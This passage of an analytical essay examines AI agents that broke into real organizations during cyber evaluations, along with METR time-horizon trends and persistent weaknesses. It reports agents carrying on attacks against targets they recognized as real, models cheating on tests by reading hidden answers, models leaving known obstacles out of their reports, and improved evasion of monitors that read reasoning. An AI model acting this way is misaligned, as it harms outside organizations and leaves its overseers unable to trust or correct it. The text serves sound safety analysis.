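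These tasks involved spreadsheets, data and ordinary programming, which a research agent would encounter. The incidents are the best evidence that an agent can start breaking into systems even when its task has nothing to do with hacking. In several cases, this began when the agent couldn't do the task as intended.

### Three organizations and Anthropic's models

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which the company's models broke into real organizations. In each test, the model had to find a flag by attacking a fictional target.

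| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Entered one company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
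| An internal test model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Misconfiguration played a much larger part here than in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the tests, had left them with access. Anthropic had also removed the safeguards it uses for customers, which it says would have blocked the attacks. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

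This seems fair for the start of each attack, when the model had good reason to think the target was fictional. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognized that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 was capable enough to carry out its attack but lacked the judgment to see that the attack was real. It had reasoned early on that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet was real, then decided that the internet wasn't real, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

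The models used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, yet neither of the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed. A model can therefore harm a poorly defended target without the advanced skills that laboratories test for.

Anthropic points out that only its newest model stopped by itself, which could mean that newer models behave better. The three incidents happened under different conditions, so they aren't a controlled comparison, and Anthropic says it would need to test more.

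### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July, when agents attempted two of its cyber challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

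AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. These conditions made harmful action much easier, but they don't explain why the agents turned to real people when their task was a cybersecurity challenge.

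All the attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The incident is therefore stronger evidence that agents will attempt such actions than that they can succeed at them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that AISI saw signs of new and possibly deceptive behavior and found the agents' actions more serious than it had expected.

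### No reliable rate

Most agents in these tests took no harmful actions outside their tasks. In AISI's test, 112 of 122 runs contained no unsanctioned action. Anthropic found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. If the "tens of thousands" of agents OpenAI launched numbered only 20,000, the lowest possible figure, about 3.5% of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

These figures can't be combined into a general rate. AISI's figure is about 1,900 times as high as Anthropic's, although Mythos 5 appears in both sets of incidents. AISI gave every agent access to the internet, while most of Anthropic's runs may have offered no easy way out. The OpenAI agents also influenced each other and tended to follow a few leaders rather than decide independently. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

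A proper comparison would test the same model on possible and impossible tasks, with and without internet access, in both cyber tests and ordinary research. Case reports can't provide this comparison because they cover only runs in which something went wrong. They also can't rank the models involved. AISI's counts of 17 actions by Mythos 5 and 2 by Sol are little evidence of which model is worse unless the two had similar numbers of runs.

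OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for customers and found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold, though the experiments were preliminary. A hundredfold drop from 3.5% would still leave about seven agents in 20,000, though seven might be too few to organize anything similar. OpenAI also acknowledges that research inside the company often runs without the safeguards it uses for customers, and an automated safety researcher might work in such a setting.

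### Whether a research model would do this

The models in these incidents had all been trained in a wide range of skills, not only research, and the most serious cases came from tests in which they were instructed to attack something. A research model that had never practised hacking and was given tasks it could complete might never behave this way.

But developers want research agents to have some of the traits behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI considers persistence crucial for solving complex tasks, yet it found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Training agents to cooperate probably also made them more likely to use the board. A research agent will often face impossible tasks, because nobody knows in advance which research questions have an answer.

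METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine which training runs were responsible, whether a developer's planned fixes address the real cause, and whether agents would have done something worse under other conditions.

### Break-ins before independent research

That summer, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both fell short on open research questions. Yet OpenAI found that a Sol agent had run code on one of Hugging Face's machines. The agent was following a method that another agent had discovered, so the incident doesn't show that Sol could have led the attack. The research model that did lead the attack was not tested on the same questions, and it might have done better than Sol.

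Even so, the order of events counts against the middle version of the claim, in which research automation comes before serious danger. By July 2026, agents could break into a real company's systems without being told to, but people still had to choose the research questions and judge the results. Agents could therefore act effectively in the world before anyone had shown that they could do research alone, which is a problem if the useful period was supposed to begin with agents that could do only the research.

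A defender of the middle version could reasonably reply that "seriously dangerous" should mean something much worse than stolen data and four copied code repositories. A useful period before catastrophic danger is still possible. But the agents could have done more harm than they did. One agent noticed it had a key that could shut down or delete Hugging Face's running machines. It wrote that using the key would pose "huge ethical risks" and left the machines alone.

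## Whether the gaps last as models improve

People who argue that a capable model can still be harmless often point to models' weakness at long tasks done without human help. METR has measured how this weakness has changed over several years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes a person four minutes. OpenAI gave some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face enough budget to work for days.

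### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives agents software tasks that people have also attempted, and takes the average time of the people who succeeded as the length of the task. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

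Here t is the length of the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% time horizon), and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the horizons up to Claude Opus 4.6, and Mineault and colleagues give the one for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
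|---|---|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

This is a 240-fold increase in about three years, or one doubling every four to five months. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the longer period from 2019 to 2025. *METR Time Horizons* expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but they can't keep up that pace once it uses a large share. When METR's researchers studied Anthropic, they saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, though Infobae reports they had little confidence in this conclusion.

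The growth rate of models' time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

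Equal steps on METR's chart may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for models than 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the jump from GPT-4 to o1 fell within this easy stretch, so progress in 2023 and 2024 may have been less impressive than it looked, though the growth since then can't be explained this way.

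### How often an agent with a long horizon fails

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected in May 2026 that a chart based on 50% success doesn't measure reliability. A simple way to think about reliability is to suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. The chance of success then halves with each added 50% horizon:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

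An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, which is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times its horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 was less reliable on the shorter tasks in METR's older set than a constant failure rate would predict. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes, about 0.09 times the 50% horizon.

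A low ratio means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. For the same 50% horizon, the agent fails more often at short tasks and succeeds more often at very long ones. The table compares METR's curve for Opus 4.5 with a constant failure rate:

| | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length of task at 99% success | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |
| Length of task at 80% success | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
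| Length of task at 50% success | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| Chance of completing a 48-hour task | 0.1% | 21% |

The first and last rows are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. But the table shows why a low ratio matters. Someone who needed four results in five to be right could trust Opus 4.5 only with tasks under half an hour, but someone who needed just one success could give it two-day tasks and expect about one attempt in five to work.

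Mineault and colleagues estimate that people have a ratio of about 0.04, even lower than that of models. They attribute this to people's ability to notice mistakes, learn during a task and change course, which lets people finish some very long tasks. A low ratio is therefore compatible with great ability, but it is always a reason to check short tasks.

Opus 4.5's low ratio may come partly from METR's choice of curve. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be 3 hours 8 minutes and its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes. The ratio would be 0.29, close to what a constant failure rate would give.

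Mineault and colleagues put the ratio of 80% to 50% horizons at about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview. They see this as a lasting gap between models and people. But if the ratio stays at 0.2 while horizons double every four months, a model's 80% horizon will reach any given length about nine months after its 50% horizon did. With a ratio of 0.09, the delay would be about 14 months. This kind of unreliability delays when an agent can do a task dependably, but doesn't prevent it.

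Reliability can also seem to stall and then improve suddenly. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the best earlier models. Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes that November. A few months later, Mythos Preview reached about four hours, according to Naam. Between the Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview measurements, METR changed its tasks and how it fits the curve, which probably accounts for some of the jump. But even if the new method doubled the figure for Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview's horizon would still be more than four times as long.

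### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results on skills that could speed up AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models. They added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgment than at coding.

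In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful when they scored them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble parts of alignment research that agents can't yet take over. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers relied on people to choose good benchmarks, and much of the field's conceptual work consists of judging whether arguments are good.

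METR also found some improvement. It rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can pass METR's bar without being worth using. One step on a verbal scale is too little evidence to estimate how fast judgment is improving. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

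Measurement is getting harder for several other reasons. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR's 12-hour estimate for it had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR had already gone from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in January (METR, 2026). Having people attempt longer tasks is also expensive, and where nobody has succeeded, METR has to estimate how long a person would need.

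Models also cheat. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. In another, it found hidden code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and scores cheating.

A pass-or-fail score is also less informative for a long task than for a short one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that researchers increasingly score the steps an agent takes as well as the result. It also found that it is hard to tell how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the software around it, since the same model can complete longer tasks with better software. Better software can therefore remove an apparent weakness without a new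 model, and a malicious user could improve the software too.

These difficulties affect any safety argument that depends on a model being bad at something. If a test can't set an upper limit on what a model can do, it can't show that the model still has the weakness.

### Weaknesses that disappeared

In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, Karnofsky (2025) pointed out that it used to be easy to name things people could do and AI couldn't, such as identifying an object in a picture or understanding an ambiguous sentence. By January 2025, he thought AI no longer had stable, well-understood limitations. Results since then support this view, at least on tasks with clear answers.

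*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that by October 2025 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% that year. The table puts some of the paper's figures beside other results.

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science questions written by PhD experts (GPQA) | 39% in November 2023 | 92% in December 2025 |
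| Very difficult mathematics (FrontierMath) | about 10% at the start of 2025 | about 25% in October 2025; 98% on the hardest part in September 2026 |
| AISI's expert-level hacking tasks | none before April 2025 | 71.4% about a year later |

Computer use, in which a model operates websites and programs made for people, has also become faster. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra with the company's updated agent software completed tasks on Mind2Web, a test of using websites, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, but slowness had been one reason not to leave such work to agents.

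One of the weaknesses that disappeared was useful for safety. In early 2026, models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, which let people monitor it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* has since estimated how long a task GPT-6 Astra can do without writing any reasoning. Its 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra did much better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles that require a model to work out a rule from a few examples. It came close to the maximum score on the researchers' tasks as a whole, which is why their estimate is so rough. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected years more of this protection.

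### Weaknesses that remain

In late 2026, models still have trouble with original research ideas, even where a computer can measure the results exactly. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six models a highly optimized version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it.

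METR compared the models with people by calculating an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. People spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

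The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be used, but that many weren't very original. Agents have beaten experts at similar work elsewhere, so the starting point probably matters, and these contestants had presumably already found the easier improvements by March 2026. Two of the most active contestants told METR that most of the time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

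Models seem to have become worse again at understanding what users want. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what people are asking for. This is one blogger's summary of mostly negative reactions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making the new models nice to work with. The post also notes that in OpenAI's own tests, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This would be a serious fault in a research assistant, and it has become worse as the models have become more capable.

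### Why models are uneven

Researchers offer several explanations for uneven skills, and they have different implications for how long a weakness will last.

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Bengio and colleagues note that the gains from reasoning models were especially large in such areas, and came mostly without larger training runs. If this is the main reason skills are uneven, a weakness should last until somebody builds a quick and accurate check, and may disappear soon after. A poor check could be worse than none, because training research judgment against it could raise a model's scores without improving its judgment. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

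The NanoGPT results suggest that each attempt must also take little computing power. Every idea in that contest takes computing power to test, and most fail. Trying an attack on a copy of a program usually takes much less.

Mineault and colleagues argue that missing data is the main cause. If they are right, a weakness should last until somebody collects the right data, and training larger models on the same kind of text won't overcome it. They suggest recording the eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity of people solving problems. Today's large sets of brain recordings mostly cover vision and language, which models already handle well.

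Agents' own logs might be an easier source of training data. Experts could mark where an agent gave up too soon, and developers could train models on their notes. But going through the logs of two failed research projects took more than a hundred hours, so even this would take a lot of expert time.

Developers also choose which weaknesses to fix, and have the most reason to fix those that cost them money. Altman said that in its next releases OpenAI would prioritize making its models easier to work with. If developers choose mainly for financial reasons, weaknesses in reading clocks or judging philosophy could last for years, while weaknesses in machine learning research should attract a lot of effort, because fixing them would speed up the companies' own work.

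The table applies these explanations to five skills. The entries are rough judgments based on the evidence so far.

| Skill | Automatic check | Training data | Commercial demand | Likely persistence of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Quick | Plentiful | Strong, since defenders need it too | Already mostly gone |
| Avoiding detection | Possible in a simulation with alarms | Scarce | Weak | Until somebody trains for it |
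| Judging machine learning research | Slow and partial | Scarce | Strong | Some years, or less with better checks |
| Judging conceptual alignment research | None that experts agree on | Scarce | Weak | Longest |
| Designing new pathogens | Requires laboratory work | Scarce | Some, from related medical research | Long, unless simulations improve |

### Hacking may mature before research judgment

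This is close to the worst order for people who hope to use AI for alignment research, because models would become skilled hackers while they still couldn't judge the research that people most need help with.

The results so far fit this prediction. In about a year, models went from solving none of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks to solving most of them. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step simulated attack, and Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. So on this one network, the model's 50% time horizon for hacking was roughly 20 hours, about as long as its horizon for ordinary software work. Over a similar period, METR's rating of models' ability to design tests rose only from clearly below its bar to borderline.

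A small difference in how fast the two skills improve could leave a long dangerous period. Suppose hacking and research judgment both start with a horizon of 16 hours and have to reach 160. If hacking doubles every four months and judgment every eight, hacking reaches 160 after about 13 months and judgment after about 27. For the 14 months in between, developers would have very capable hackers that they couldn't trust to judge safety research. In reality, research judgment starts well behind hacking, which would make the period longer.

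The order might be less bad than this for two reasons. Alignment research includes plenty of work that can be reliably checked, such as reducing sycophancy, and agents should improve at it about as quickly as they improve at hacking. The weak version of the claim can also hold, and agents can do some useful safety work, even if their judgment lags. But people would still have to decide whether the results justify trusting a more powerful model.

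Some of the skills needed for serious harm are also hard to train. GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection in Irregular's challenges, and no better at predicting how changes to a gene-therapy virus affect its assembly. The biology result is more encouraging, because checking such predictions takes laboratory work. Avoiding detection is easier to practise, since a simulated network can record whether an alarm went off. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That skill differs from hiding in a network, but the improvement is another sign that weakness at stealth may not last.

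### Slower progress on real work

These trends all come from tests, and performance on real work may be improving much more slowly. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real research is growing, and puts the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents at only 16 minutes.

Differences between METR's tasks and ordinary jobs make this plausible. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of these differences: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. He also criticizes METR for basing its human completion times on a small, unrepresentative group of people. These objections also apply to hacking tests. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, while real networks have defenders who respond to an attacker's mistakes.

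How slow the progress looks depends on the success rate one chooses. METR's curve can turn the success rates that OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours into rough time horizons, if we take three and six hours as typical lengths:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 h 21 min |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. This calculation is rough because it uses only two success rates for each month, the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, and researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. But the October figure of 17 minutes is close to Naam's estimate, and the calculation suggests that both sides may be describing the same agents, which are getting better at long tasks about as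 fast as the benchmarks indicate but still often fail at short ones.

Slow progress in reliability is a bigger problem for safety research than for many kinds of attack. A developer who relies on an agent's study of a model's safety needs that study to be right, while an attacker whose failures go unnoticed can keep trying.
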